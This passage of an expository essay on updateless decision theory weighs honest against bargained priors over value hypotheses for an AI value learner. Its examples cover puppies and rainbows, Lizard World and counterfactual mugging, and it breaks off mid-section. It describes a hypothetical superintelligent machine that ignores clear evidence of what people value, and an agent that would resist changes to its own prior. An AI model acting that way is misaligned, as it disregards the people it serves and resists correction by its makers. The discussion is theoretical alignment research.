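# Fair priors and honest priors over values: should an agent act on a bargained prior it does not believe?

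## Priors, policies and uncertainty about one's values

Decision theory studies how an agent (a person, firm or machine) should choose when it is not certain what its choices will bring about. The usual theory uses probabilities, which measure how likely the agent thinks each state of affairs is, and utilities, which measure how good each outcome would be. Most of the theory concerns uncertainty about facts, but an agent can also be uncertain about its utilities. It may not know which account of what is good, or of what the people it serves want, is right. It could weigh each account by how probable it thinks that account is. Or it could treat the accounts as parties to a negotiation and use the weights they would reach in a fair bargain, even if they don't match its beliefs.

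In *Geometric UDT* (November 2025), the AI alignment theorist Abram Demski called the first set of weights an honest prior and the second a fair prior. The problem arose when Demski asked how a machine that never revises its probabilities could learn human values, when learning seems to mean revising them.

### Credence, prior and updating

Philosophers call a degree of belief a credence. Someone who is 80% confident of rain has a credence of 0.8 in rain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* sets out two rules that most Bayesians accept. First, credences can't be negative, and those in a full list of mutually exclusive possibilities must add up to 1. Second, when evidence comes in, the agent sets its credence in every possibility the evidence rules out to zero, then scales up the rest by a common factor so that they add up to 1 again. The credences held before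 the evidence are called the prior, and revising them this way is called updating.

Suppose a woman has one of two urns in front of her and thinks each equally likely. Urn A holds eight red balls and two white, and urn B holds two red and eight white. Before she draws a ball, the four possibilities are urn A and red (0.4), urn A and white (0.1), urn B and red (0.1), and urn B and white (0.4). She draws red, which rules out both white possibilities. The remaining 0.4 and 0.1 add up to 0.5, so she doubles them to make them add up to 1, and is now 80% confident that she has urn A. If she puts the ball back each time and draws red five times in all, her credence in urn A passes 99.9%.

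Enough evidence outweighs almost any prior, provided that she keeps updating and did not start with a credence of zero. If she had begun with only a 1% credence in urn A, five reds would still have raised it to about 91%, and ten to more than 99.9%.

Bayesians disagree about which priors are reasonable. Some allow any prior that obeys the rules of probability, while others also require an agent to spread its credence evenly unless it has a reason not to. An honest prior is just whatever credences the agent actually has, so the idea does not depend on who is right. It is the natural guide to action because of the link between belief and betting. On a simple version of that link, someone with a credence of 0.8 in urn A can pay up to $80 for a ticket that pays $100 if the urn is A. An agent that acted on weights other than its credences would turn down some bets it considers good and take others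 it considers bad. Anyone who recommends a bargained prior has to explain why that is acceptable.

### Several candidate utility functions

A utility function assigns each outcome a number, its utility. An option's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The standard advice is to pick the option with the highest expected utility.

Now take a trustee with $100 to spend for a founder who has died and left an unclear will. The founder wanted the money to go either to a library or to a hospital. Each possibility is a value hypothesis: a candidate account of the true values, with a utility function of its own. To keep the arithmetic easy, let the library hypothesis score a division of the money by the dollars that reach the library, and the hospital hypothesis by the dollars that reach the hospital. The trustee has a credence of 0.6 in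 the library and 0.4 in the hospital. If the library gets x dollars, the expected utility is

0.6x + 0.4(100 − x) = 40 + 0.2x,

which rises with every dollar the library receives. The best option by this measure gives the library everything, for an expected utility of 60. An even split scores 50.

This calculation treats the founder's wishes as a fact like any other. *Geometric UDT* does the same for human values, using a single utility function that scores each outcome according to whichever hypothesis about values is true. The trustee can therefore gather evidence about values. A letter in the founder's handwriting would shift her credences just as drawing a red ball shifts a credence about urns. Many philosophers instead represent uncertain desires by a set of utility functions with no weights on them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* surveys this approach and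 its decision rules.

### Acts and policies

An agent that expects evidence can choose in two ways. An updateful agent waits for the observation, updates on it, and picks the act that then looks best. An updateless agent chooses a policy in advance, which is a complete plan with an instruction for every observation it might make. It picks the policy with the highest expected utility under its prior and follows it whatever it observes. With two possible observations and two available acts, there are four policies to compare.

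An updateless agent usually still responds to evidence, because a good policy already contains the right response to each observation. Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (August 2009), the founding text of what came to be called updateless decision theory (UDT), illustrates this with an urn of five red and five white balls. Someone draws the balls without putting them back, while a machine watches and states, before each draw, a probability that the next ball is red. The more probability it gave to the colour that appears, the better its score. The machine never updates. It looks for the function from past draws to predictions that has the best average score. That function gives the share of red among the balls still in the urn, which is the same prediction an updating agent would make.

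In Dai's first version of the theory, the agent used its prior to choose each act separately. The LessWrong reference entry *Updateless Decision Theory* explains why Dai moved to whole policies. Suppose an agent sees the result of a coin toss and then picks either $10 or $20, but gets nothing if a simulation of it, shown the opposite result, would have picked differently. If the agent chooses separately for each result, it can end up taking $10 because it expects the simulation to do the same. Comparing whole policies avoids this, because taking $20 whatever the coin shows pays more than any other policy.

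### Why some theorists favour updateless choice

Updateful and updateless agents choose differently when the payoff in one possible outcome depends on what the agent would have done in another. The standard example comes from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (March 2009). A being called Omega, which never lies and can predict people's choices, tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, Omega asks for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays $10,000, but only to someone who would have handed over the $100 on tails. The agent is told that the coin has landed tails and must decide whether to hand over the $100.

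An updateful agent refuses. It has seen tails, so its credence in heads is zero, and paying would just cost it $100. An updateless agent compares the two policies as they looked before the toss. Refusing is worth nothing either way, while paying is worth

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950,

and so it pays. Nesov closes off the easy excuses for doing so. Omega will never come back, so there is no reputation to protect. The coin lands tails in practically every branch of the many-worlds picture of quantum physics, so no parallel self collects the prize. Nor did the agent have a chance to bind itself beforehand, say by a contract to forfeit $1,000 if it refused.

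The argument for paying starts from that missing contract. An agent that knew of the game in advance would have wanted to sign it, so an updateful agent may end up spending money to stop its later self from doing what that later self will consider rational. *Updateless Decision Theory* classes this as dynamic inconsistency, a conflict between what an agent wants at different times, and argues that it matters in practice because a machine with such a conflict has an incentive to modify itself, which is risky. In a much older example of the problem, Ulysses has the crew tie him to the mast because he foresees that the sirens will change his mind. He would do better still if he could hold his course untied, as an updateless agent can. Such an agent even carries out plans it never had the chance to make, provided it would have made them. The essay *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as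 commitment* describes this more gently, as cooperation with one's past self.

Many people still find it absurd to give up $100 for a prize that can no longer come. Philosophers have had a similar dispute about agents who follow standard decision theory into a disastrous series of choices because they cannot bind themselves. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne argued in 2004 that such disasters do not count against the theory. Meacham (2010) replied in *Binding and Its Consequences* that their defence has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory, and suggested rejecting it. In Nesov's case, the two camps agree on the sums but disagree about whether an agent should do them from its position now or its position before the toss.

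An objection in the discussion under Nesov's post shows how much an updateless agent's choice depends on its prior. A commenter imagined a second being that pays $10,000 to people who would *refuse* Omega. If an agent expects to meet the second being with probability p and Omega otherwise, the policy of paying is worth $4,950 × (1 − p) and the policy of refusing is worth $10,000 × p. Paying wins only if p is below about 33%. An updateless agent that had put p at 40% would go on refusing even after it met Omega and not the second being. Unlike in the urn case, the effect of a bad prior does not fade here. The same can happen with values if some of the hypotheses are nosy, meaning that they also care what happens in possible worlds where a different hypothesis is true.

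### Bargaining

Economists call an outcome Pareto-optimal if nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse. When two people divide $100, every division that uses up the money is Pareto-optimal, even giving it all to one person. A theory of fair bargains therefore has to rule out some Pareto-optimal outcomes.

*The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) derives a single solution from four conditions. No alternative may be better for both parties. If the parties' positions are symmetrical, they must gain equally. If some options are removed but the agreed one remains, it must still be the agreed one. The outcome must not depend on the units in which each party's utility is measured. The only rule that satisfies all four conditions is the Nash bargaining solution. Among the options that leave neither party worse off than at the disagreement point, which is what each would get if the talks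 failed, it selects the one that maximises the product of their gains over that point. *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem* (Roth, 1977) later showed that the first condition can be replaced by the requirement that both parties end up strictly better off than at the disagreement point, with the same result.

Suppose that one of the two people dividing $100 will get $20 from elsewhere if they fail to agree, and the other will get nothing. If the first person's share is x, the gains are x − 20 and 100 − x, and the product to maximise is

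(x − 20)(100 − x) = −x² + 120x − 2,000.

The product peaks where its slope, 120 − 2x, is zero, so the first person gets $60 and the second $40. Each is then $40 better off than without a deal, which makes the product 1,600, compared with 1,500 if the first person got $50 or $70. Without the fallback, the two would have split the money evenly, so the $20 fallback gets the first person an extra $10.

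The division that maximizes the product doesn't depend on the units of utility, which matters because value hypotheses have no obvious common unit. Multiplying the second person's utilities by ten makes the product ten times larger at every division, so the peak stays at $60. With a credence-weighted sum, a change of units can change the decision. If the trustee had counted each hospital dollar as two units instead of one, she would have maximized her sum by giving everything to the hospital.

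Bargaining can also reverse the verdict that an agent should pay Omega. If we treat the heads case and the tails case as two parties, with refusal as the disagreement point, they strike no deal, because paying leaves the tails party $100 worse off and the heads party has nothing to offer in return. Demski's *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* (August 2024) makes this point and adds that such a payment might still be part of some larger bargain.

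In the trustee example, the two hypotheses about the founder could bargain over the $100, with nothing for either if they fail to agree. The bargain maximises the product x(100 − x), which gives an even split whatever the trustee's credences are. An even split maximises expected utility only if the hypotheses have equal weights, in which case every other division ties with it. The trustee therefore has to decide whether to act on the 60 and 40 she believes or the 50 and 50 that came out of the bargain. If she follows her credences, there is a 40% chance that the cause the founder cared about gets nothing. If she follows the bargain, that cause is sure of $50, but by her own credences she gives up ten units of expected utility.

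## How an honest prior can ignore the correct values

The trustee can still fund the right cause if she finds a letter in the founder's handwriting before she spends the money. But an updateless agent with an honest prior can read and understand the same letter and still fund the wrong cause. This can happen when its value hypotheses are nosy, meaning that they also assign value to what happens in worlds where they are false.

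### Puppies and rainbows

*Geometric UDT* introduces the problem with a toy case in two versions. The builders of a superintelligent machine have narrowed human values down to two hypotheses they consider equally likely, that humans value puppies and that humans value rainbows. The machine will fill the universe with one or the other. If humans value rainbows, a universe of rainbows has a utility of 100. If humans value puppies, a universe of puppies has a utility of 90, because puppies are harder to produce in bulk. Filling the universe with the one humans don't value has a utility of 0. Within three seconds of starting up, the machine will have seen enough of humans to tell which hypothesis is true.

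A policy specifies what the machine makes in the rainbow world and what it makes in the puppy world, so there are four policies. In version 1, each hypothesis is scored only on what happens in its own world. Making rainbows in both worlds scores points only if humans value rainbows, so its expected score is 0.5 × 100 = 50. Giving the people in each world what they value scores 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 90 = 95, the highest of the four. The machine chooses this policy before it has seen anything, and it behaves exactly like a machine that learns.

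A commenter under *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* described a similar case. One envelope contains $100, opening the other costs $10,000, and a long computation reveals which is which. An updateless agent with enough time runs the computation and opens the right envelope. Without enough time it opens neither, because a random pick has an expected value of 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10,000 = −$4,950. The commenter could not see what updating would add. Demski replied that updateless learning works fine in cases like this, and that the trouble comes from a different kind of hypothesis.

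In version 2 both hypotheses are nosy, and each gives the other world the same weight as its own. If humans value rainbows, the machine gets 100 for making rainbows in the rainbow world and another 100 if it would have made them in the puppy world. Making rainbows in both worlds now scores 0.5 × (100 + 100) = 100.

| Policy | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Puppies in both worlds | 45 | 90 |
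| Rainbows in both worlds | 50 | 100 |
| Rainbows in the puppy world, puppies in the rainbow world | 0 | 95 |
| Puppies in the puppy world, rainbows in the rainbow world | 95 | 95 |

So the updateless machine makes rainbows in both worlds. In the puppy world, it learns within three seconds that humans value puppies and has no doubt about it, but it follows its policy and makes rainbows anyway. The people there get nothing they value, whereas the policy in the bottom row would have given them 90. Some readers think rainbows are the right choice for values of this kind, but they accept the arithmetic.

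The bottom two rows tie in version 2. Giving the people in each world what they value scores no better than giving them the opposite, so the machine gains nothing by finding out which world it is in.

### How a utility function can depend on other worlds

Version 2 can look confused because events outside a world should not affect its score. Demski's single utility function counts puppies only when scoring the puppy world, so it seems unable to count puppies in the rainbow world.

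The way around this problem depends on what a world contains. Demski uses a standard idea from logic, treating a world as a complete list of which statements are true and which are false. A simple utility function that values puppies counts the true statements of the form "there is a puppy at this place". But the list can also include statements about what would have happened in other circumstances, such as what the machine would have made if humans had valued rainbows, and a utility function can count those too. Demski describes them as "windows to other worlds".

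This can cause trouble even if nobody believes that other worlds exist, as long as something in the actual world represents them well enough. Someone in the puppy world might run a detailed simulation of the rainbow world, or think through carefully what would have happened there. Even mathematics could be enough. If mathematical statements are true or false, then some of them describe each world, either exactly or to a good approximation. Demski also mentions the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to fixed rules. Someone who cares what happens to puppy-like patterns in the Game of Life, whether or not any computer ever runs them, has nosy values.

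Most mathematical facts make no difference to the machine's choice, because it has no control over them. The exceptions are computations that model the machine. An accurate model of the puppy world has to include the machine and its policy, so by choosing a policy the machine also determines the result of that computation.

A hypothesis can be nosy in effect even when its utility function counts only puppies in its own world. Suppose that in the puppy world, Omega simulates the rainbow world and creates or destroys puppies depending on what the machine does there. Anyone who cares about the puppies then has a reason to care what the machine does in the rainbow world.

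### Why the evidence cancels

A little algebra shows what happens to the evidence. Let pᵢ be the prior probability of hypothesis i. Let n be the weight on the other world under each hypothesis, from 0 (none) to 1 (as much as on the hypothesis's own world). Now consider the policy's instruction for a single observation o.

If hypothesis i is true, this instruction matters in two ways. The agent may see o and carry the instruction out in the actual world, which has probability P(o if i is true). It would also carry the instruction out in the other world if it saw o there, which has probability P(o if the other is true), and hypothesis i counts that at a rate of n. All of this applies only if i is true, so the total has to be multiplied by pᵢ. The weight of hypothesis i in choosing what to do after o is therefore

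pᵢ × [P(o if i is true) + n × P(o if the other is true)].

For each observation, the updateless agent multiplies each hypothesis's utility for an act by that hypothesis's weight, adds up the results, and picks the act with the highest total.

When n is 0, the second term disappears and the weight is pᵢ × P(o if i is true). These are the numbers an updating agent gets before it scales its credences to sum to 1, like the 0.4 and 0.1 left over after the red ball. Scaling them doesn't change which act ranks highest, so the two agents choose the same act.

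When n is 1, the bracket is the same for both hypotheses, because it is the sum of the same two probabilities. Multiplying both weights by it leaves their ratio at its prior value. This is true for any observation, however strongly it favours one hypothesis.

Between these extremes, evidence can multiply the ratio between the two weights by at most 1/n. Five red draws from the urn were 1,024 times as likely if the urn was A, enough to raise an updating agent's credence from 1% to about 91%. Suppose an updateless agent gets equally strong evidence for a value hypothesis with a prior of 1%, and n is 0.5. The ratio of the weights not quite doubles, so the hypothesis goes from 1% of the total weight to about 2%. Evidence as strong as a thousand red draws would still leave it at about 2%.

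In the puppy world, the machine sees the strongest possible evidence, something it would always see if humans value puppies and never see if they value rainbows. The puppy hypothesis has a weight of 0.5 × [1 + n × 0] = 0.5, and puppies are worth 90, for a total of 45. The rainbow hypothesis has a weight of 0.5 × [0 + n × 1] = 0.5n, and rainbows are worth 100, for a total of 50n. Rainbows have the higher total when n is greater than 0.9.

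That threshold is lower when the stakes are higher. If a universe of rainbows were worth 1,000 instead of 100, the rainbow total would be 500n, and any n above 0.09 would be enough. A hypothesis that gives other worlds very little weight can still determine what happens in them if its utilities are large. Value hypotheses have no obvious common unit, so it may be hard to say whether the right figure is 100 or 1,000.

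The puppy hypothesis's own nosiness doesn't affect this calculation, because its weight in the puppy world is 0.5 either way. One nosy hypothesis with high enough stakes can therefore override an ordinary one that happens to be correct.

The prior matters just as much. With n at 1 and the original utilities, the machine makes rainbows in both worlds if its prior for puppies is below about 52.6%. Above that, it makes puppies in both worlds, and the people in the rainbow world lose out. If rainbows are worth 1,000, the threshold rises to about 92%. In either case, the builders' initial guess and the size of the utilities determine the outcome, and the three seconds of observation make no difference.

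### The origin of nosy hypotheses

*Geometric UDT* credits the discovery and the name "nosy neighbors" to Diffractor (Alex Appel). The idea had come up seven years earlier in the comments under Demski's post *Complete Class* (2018), where Demski described a conversation with Appel about an updateless agent that is unsure whether vegetarians or meat-eaters are right. A vegetarian hypothesis is nosy if it counts the meat people eat even in the world where meat-eaters are right, rather than only in the world where vegetarians are right.

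Another commenter, cousin_it, found nosy values irrational and parodied them with a man who thanks Zeus for telling him that cows have feelings, then adds that eating cows would still be wrong if Zeus had told him they have none. Diffractor accepted this as a fair example of a nosy preference but did not think it so unreasonable. Diffractor argued that someone who thinks about a mathematical universe whose inhabitants have decided that torture is good might well hope for a stray cosmic ray to flip the sign of an agent's utility function there.

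In reply, cousin_it replaced Zeus with HAL, a computer that can malfunction. If HAL had wrongly reported that cows have no feelings, eating them would still have been wrong. But ordinary reasoning about unreliable evidence explains this without nosy values, because the cows have feelings in both cases and only the report changes. A preference is nosy only if it persists when the facts that were supposed to justify it are different.

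Many ordinary moral views look nosy on this definition. Someone who opposes slavery will usually say that it would be wrong even if they had grown up approving of it. A commenter under *Geometric UDT* complained that the name is unfair, because the "nice neighbors" it implies would not care if everyone around them were being tortured. Demski rejects the simple remedy of giving nosy hypotheses a probability of zero, because human values may well be nosy. The argument would hold even if they were not, because an agent that starts out open to many hypotheses will also give weight to some senseless ones.

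Diffractor had already described the mechanism in a 2018 comment. An agent that judges outcomes from its prior evaluates what happens in each world by a mixture of all the utility functions, each weighted by how much importance it assigns to that world. Diffractor concluded that building an updateless value learner would be a bad idea if its prior included utility functions with preferences over all worlds, because those functions would add a lot of "extra junk" to our own.

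Demski suggested in the same thread that caring about other worlds might work like probability, so that a hypothesis that cares more about other worlds has to care less about its own. In the puppies case, a fully nosy hypothesis would then count each world at half strength. If only the rainbow hypothesis is nosy, this limit solves the problem. In the puppy world, rainbows fall from 50 to 25 and lose to puppies at 45. If both hypotheses are nosy, puppies also fall, to 22.5, and rainbows still win. The limit stops a hypothesis from gaining influence just by being nosy, but it does not restore the effect of the evidence when both hypotheses are nosy.

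### Lizard World

The same thing can go wrong with beliefs about the world, even if the agent is certain of its values. In *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness*, Demski imagines an agent whose prior gives Earth and Lizard World a 50% chance each. The lizards there value updateful behaviour for its own sake, and they richly reward anyone whose policy matches what an updateful agent would do if it ignored the reward.

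The agent then finds itself on Earth and sees no lizards, and Omega asks it for $100. As with the being who pays people to refuse Omega, the agent's choice depends on its prior and not on what it has seen since. At even odds, it refuses if the lizards' reward is more than the $4,950 that paying is worth on Earth. A smaller prior for Lizard World only raises the reward needed to make the agent refuse, to about $490,000 at 1% and about $5 billion at one in a million.

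Demski is concerned about how many such possibilities a realistic prior contains. An agent needs a broad prior to learn. The usual theoretical example is the Solomonoff prior, which covers every world that a computer program could generate and favours those with short programs. A prior that broad gives some probability to many strange worlds, and what the agent does here might be rewarded or punished in any of them. Demski sees a similar danger for a machine trying to learn which prior its makers actually hold, because hypotheses about the correct prior can be nosy too.

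A commenter asked whether this problem is specific to updateless agents. An ordinary Bayesian might start out fairly confident that a god who never otherwise intervenes will reward people after death for not eating apples, and so avoid apples for life. Demski replied that an updateful agent has better defences against this. Evidence can lower its credence in the god. A preference for simple hypotheses either penalises the god hypothesis in advance or lets it gain credence only for good reason. Designers can also correct the agent's estimates of value directly. An updateless agent facing Lizard World keeps the same prior weight on it despite evidence and correction. Simplicity does not help much either, because the lizards may reward conduct in many worlds, so the hypothesis need not single out Earth.

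Demski allowed that an upper limit on utilities might help, because lizards who reward conduct in many worlds would then have less to offer for conduct on Earth. But they could get around this by rewarding only agents who refuse in every world.

LessWrong's reference entry *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, which Demski last edited in May 2026, says only that UDT "in some senses, does not learn". A comment under a later copy of the 2024 essay, titled *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, makes the broader claim that no perfectly updateless agent can learn, because learning means eventually moving on from the prior, and an agent cannot do that while worlds it has ruled out keep influencing its choices. This is too strong if learning just means responding correctly to evidence, since the machine in version 1 does that. But it is right about agents whose priors contain influences like the lizards', because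 those influences never expire.

The strongest reply to Lizard World is that the effects of imaginary worlds may cancel out. For every world that rewards refusing Omega, there may be another that rewards paying. An updateless agent would be led astray only if its prior favored one kind of world, and the objector saw no reason to assume that it usually does. Demski admitted overstating the case but doubted that everything cancels. The revised claim was that an agent with a broad prior that nobody designed with this problem in mind will probably face many situations where other possible worlds influence it more than what it knows about its own.

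The revised claim is easier to defend, because large rewards can still change the agent's decision when they nearly cancel. Suppose the agent assigns 1% probability to lizards who give it $10 million for refusing Omega, and 0.9% to rivals who give it $10 million for paying Omega. Refusing is worth $100,000 in expectation. Paying is worth $90,000 from the rivals and about $4,860 from Omega, so the agent refuses, even though the rivals cancel nine-tenths of the lizards' influence. There is no particular reason to expect a prior that favours simple worlds to balance the two more exactly.

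Cancellation offers even less protection in the puppies case. To offset the rainbow hypothesis, the prior would need a nosy hypothesis on which rainbows are bad, with about the same probability and the same stakes. The builders have narrowed human values down to two serious candidates, and that hypothesis is not one of them.

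## The case for acting on the honest prior

Defenders of the honest prior start from the definition of expected utility. An agent that chooses with its own credences picks the policy with the highest expected utility by those credences. A policy chosen with any other weights, such as those of a bargained prior, can at most tie by that measure and will often do worse.

### The price of a different prior

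In the puppies case with two fully nosy hypotheses, making rainbows in both worlds scored 100, while the learning policy, which makes whatever the people in each world value, scored 95.

Responding to the evidence loses as little as five units in a hundred only because the two utilities are close and the odds are even. If a universe of rainbows were worth 1,000, the learning policy would score 545 against 1,000. With the original utilities and only a 10% credence in puppies, it would score 99 against 180.

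The learning policy never beats both of the policies that ignore the evidence, puppies everywhere and rainbows everywhere, because its score is exactly halfway between theirs whatever the weights. All three tie when the weight on puppies is about 52.6%. That is the only prior under which an agent could pick the learning policy, and even then it would have no reason to prefer it.

An honest updateless agent still uses evidence when doing so helps. In *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness*, Demski has an imagined critic defend such an agent by arguing that it departs from the best response to its knowledge only for a good reason. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) give an example of such a reason in *Understanding Trust*. Omega has a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it may pay $100 to an agent that would have handed over the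 $10. Before the real toss, Omega lets the agent watch some practice tosses.

Suppose 99 of 100 practice tosses land heads. If Omega bases the prize on what the agent would have done after those same tosses, the agent should refuse to pay, because paying is a good deal only when the chance of heads is below 10/11. If Omega instead averages over all the practice results the agent might have seen, the agent should pay regardless of which results it sees, because being willing to pay after 99 heads raises its chance of the prize even in cases where the coin favours tails. Fully nosy values have the same structure, in that the best policy does not depend on the evidence because the payoff does not.

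### "Just make rainbows"

A commenter under *Geometric UDT* accepted Demski's arithmetic and thought the machine had made the right choice. The commenter argued that if, under both hypotheses, it doesn't matter which world is actual, there is no point in finding out, and the machine should make rainbows because they take fewer resources to make.

Suppose the builders tossed a fair coin before starting the machine to decide whether it would make puppies in both worlds or rainbows in both. By the puppy hypothesis's utility function, the toss gives a half chance of 180, which is worth 90, the same as the learning policy. By the rainbow hypothesis's, it gives a half chance of 200, which is worth 100, again the same as the learning policy. So by either utility function, three seconds of careful observation are worth no more than a coin toss.

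Demski replied that the answer depends on what the 50–50 split represents. If it is the best description of what people prefer, the machine should make rainbows. If it describes their credences about true values they don't yet know, it is best for them to get whatever those values favour. The commenter then suggested that the first answer would also apply if the split describes credences but both hypotheses care about the two worlds equally. Demski conceded that the expected-utility argument for tying the machine's values to those of its makers assumes that the hypotheses are not nosy, and appealed instead to what is better by people's true values, whatever they are.

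The commenter thought the rainbow policy looks so bad because real people have attitudes the example leaves out, such as wanting the machine to follow a good process. The example also assumes that people care about the other world as much as their own, which few do. If each hypothesis counted the other world at half weight, rainbows everywhere would score 75 and the learning policy would still score 95, so the honest prior would recommend learning. Someone who is appalled by what happens in the puppy world probably thinks that people's own values should matter most in their own world. If humans do think that, the builders should include it in the utility functions rather than change the prior. Another commenter proposed roughly this repair, in which the machine would prefer to match the values it observes around it instead of preferring to get things right across all worlds.

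The repair does not help if human values are nosy, as Demski thinks they may be. A defender of the honest prior then has to accept the rainbows as the losing side of a good bet, like the $100 that an updateless agent hands to Omega. In the discussion reproduced with *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, Demski already allowed that someone who thinks nosy values always make sense could be content with UDT and treat the supposed problem as a series of counterfactual muggings.

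Nonsensical hypotheses need a different answer, since nobody wants to lose a bet because of them. Demski's imagined critic says that the machine should have exactly its makers' prior. A broader prior would make it sacrifice utility for worlds the makers don't believe in, and a better-informed one might make it turn down trades they would endorse. This answers Lizard World in principle, because the makers can give that hypothesis as little credence as they like. It is harder to carry out, because the machine's prior is only as good as its makers' description of their beliefs, and people don't know their own priors well enough to write them down. When Demski points this out, the critic agrees that the machine should learn which prior is theirs.

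### Immodesty

So far the defence has assumed that the agent should judge policies by its own credences. Demski objects that a reason found in the prior is not always a good one, and that people usually just assume the prior in a decision problem is trustworthy. The critic replies that the agent has nothing better to trust, and cites a result about the practical value of beliefs.

The result concerns scoring rules, which measure how far a credence is from the truth. Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, shows how some natural measures go wrong, using the example of an urn with one red, one green and one blue ball, from which someone will draw one at random. Suppose we measure inaccuracy by adding up the gaps between an agent's three credences and the truth. A sensible agent with a credence of 1/3 in each colour is off by 4/3, whichever ball is drawn. An agent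 with a credence of zero in every colour is off by only 1, so it counts as more accurate. Strictly proper scoring rules prevent this, because under them an agent with coherent credences always expects its own credences to score better than any alternative. Philosophers call this property immodesty, and Pérez Carballo, in *Generalized Immodesty Principles in Epistemic Utility Theory*, describes it as one of the better known constraints on measures of epistemic value.

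Levinstein argues that an agent should use a strictly proper scoring rule because credences are for making decisions. Suppose Alice is 60% confident of rain. Taking an umbrella gives her a utility of −1 if it rains and −2 if it doesn't, while leaving it at home gives her −4 and 0. She should take it if her credence in rain is above 0.4. If she acted on a credence of 0.3, she would leave it at home, for an expected utility of −2.4 instead of −1.4. Acting on 0.5 would make no difference, because she would still take the umbrella.

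But Alice doesn't know which decisions she will face. Suppose someone will offer her a ticket that pays $2 if it rains, at a random price between nothing and $2. If her credence is x and she acts on y, she expects to lose (x − y)² dollars compared with acting on x. Since her credence is 0.6, acting on 0.5 now costs her a cent, and acting on 0.3 costs her nine cents. Levinstein uses a theorem of the statistician Mark Schervish to extend this to other mixtures of decisions. As long as Alice doesn't rule out any range of betting odds, her expected losses form a strictly proper scoring rule, and she expects to do worse by acting on any credence other than her own.

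This gives the trustee a reason to act on her 60 and 40 instead of the bargained 50 and 50. Levinstein assumes that neither the agent's acts nor its credences affect the facts it is uncertain about, and that it doesn't value any belief for its own sake. Those conditions hold for the trustee and the machine, since nothing either of them does can change what the founder or humanity values. Levinstein also assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, so the result can't persuade anyone who doubts that it should. The result does show that an agent can't regard a bargained prior as more accurate than its own.

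Demski replies that the result covers only alternatives the agent can write down in full. Alice can consistently think that Bob's credences are more accurate than hers because he has more information, or that her own will be more accurate next year. She doesn't know what those credences are, so she can't adopt them now. Levinstein agrees. If Alice expects Bob to be more accurate, she would rather act on his credences than on her own, even though her scoring rule is strictly proper.

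The critic has an answer to this, based on what philosophers call the reflection principle. If A trusts B about some proposition X, then

P_A(X, given that P_B(X) = y) = y.

Once A learns that B's credence in X is y, A's own credence in X becomes y through ordinary updating, so A doesn't need a separate step to swap its prior for another. An updateless agent can do the equivalent by treating B's opinion as a possible observation and including the right response to it in its policy.

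Levinstein gives an example of how far ordinary updating can go. Suppose Bob is always certain of the opposite of the truth. Alice would be foolish to adopt his credences, but she would gladly ask him who won last night's game, because she could then believe the reverse. She can get everything Bob's opinion is worth by updating her own prior on it.

Demski still thinks A may be unable to plan for every opinion B might hold, because A would have to represent them all and B's beliefs may be at least as complex as its own. The critic grants that a limited agent may need shortcuts, but Demski worries that this still treats UDT as the ideal that limited agents can only approximate.

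That argument gives little support to a bargained prior, whichever side is right. Bob's credences deserve trust because they reflect information that Alice lacks, but a bargained prior contains no information that the agent lacks. The agent calculates it from its own credences, the hypotheses' utilities and the disagreement point, before observing anything. In the puppies case, the only weight that supports the learning policy is about 52.6%, which the builders can calculate by hand. The immodesty result applies to exactly this kind of fully specified alternative.

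### Whether the agent would change its prior

Another test is whether an agent that can rewrite itself would replace the way it makes decisions. If it would, its makers can't count on it to keep behaving as they intended. In the puppies case, a machine with honest credences would decline to adopt a bargained prior that led it to the learning policy. It expects 100 units without the change and 95 with it, so it would give up as much as 5 units to prevent the change.

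Demski's imagined critic argued that any departure from updateless choice gives an agent a reason to modify itself. In 2024 Demski replied that nobody had proved updateless agents have no such reason. The following year, Demski and colleagues proved this for agents that choose whole policies. They assume policy fairness, meaning a policy's expected utility depends only on the agent's outward behaviour. For every policy that includes self-modification, another produces the same outward behaviour without it. For instance, a robot could pretend to resolder its circuits and then act as the altered robot would have acted. The two policies have the same expected utility, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

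The authors find the theorem unsatisfying because the agent settles everything in one calculation and never has to trust a later decision. Policy fairness is also a large assumption. A commenter under *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* pointed out that when a person decides how to program a machine, their choice probably resembles other people's choices, but when the machine decides the same question a thousand years later, it may resemble other superintelligences instead. If those resemblances affect the outcome, it matters who makes the decision, even if the resulting act is the same.

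The theorem holds for any prior. An agent that started with a bargained prior, and had no other credences, would also expect to gain nothing by changing it. So stability shows only that an agent that already has honest credences has no reason to give them up, not that honest priors are better in general.

An agent that tries to keep both priors also faces a problem. *Geometric UDT* uses the honest prior to set the disagreement point, then chooses a policy that may not be the best one by that prior. If the agent uses its honest credences to decide whether to continue with that policy, then in the puppies case it will compare 95 with 100 and switch back. It can avoid this by using the bargained weights for that decision too, but then its honest credences no longer guide any decision after the bargain, and it is hard to see in what sense it still believes them. Levinstein mentions functionalists,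 who think that beliefs make sense only through how they combine with desires to produce action. A functionalist would probably say this agent has changed its mind.

### Lollipops and paperclips

The AI researcher Richard Ngo and Martín Soto, who has worked with Demski on updateless decision theory, discussed how much an agent acting on its honest prior should be willing to give up for values it doesn't have. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, a collection of brief posts, Ngo asked how an agent that reasons from near-total ignorance could know what it cares about. Soto suggested that the agent could treat its values as another unknown quantity to maximise. But he added that possible worlds in which it cares a lot about easily made things would then exploit it.

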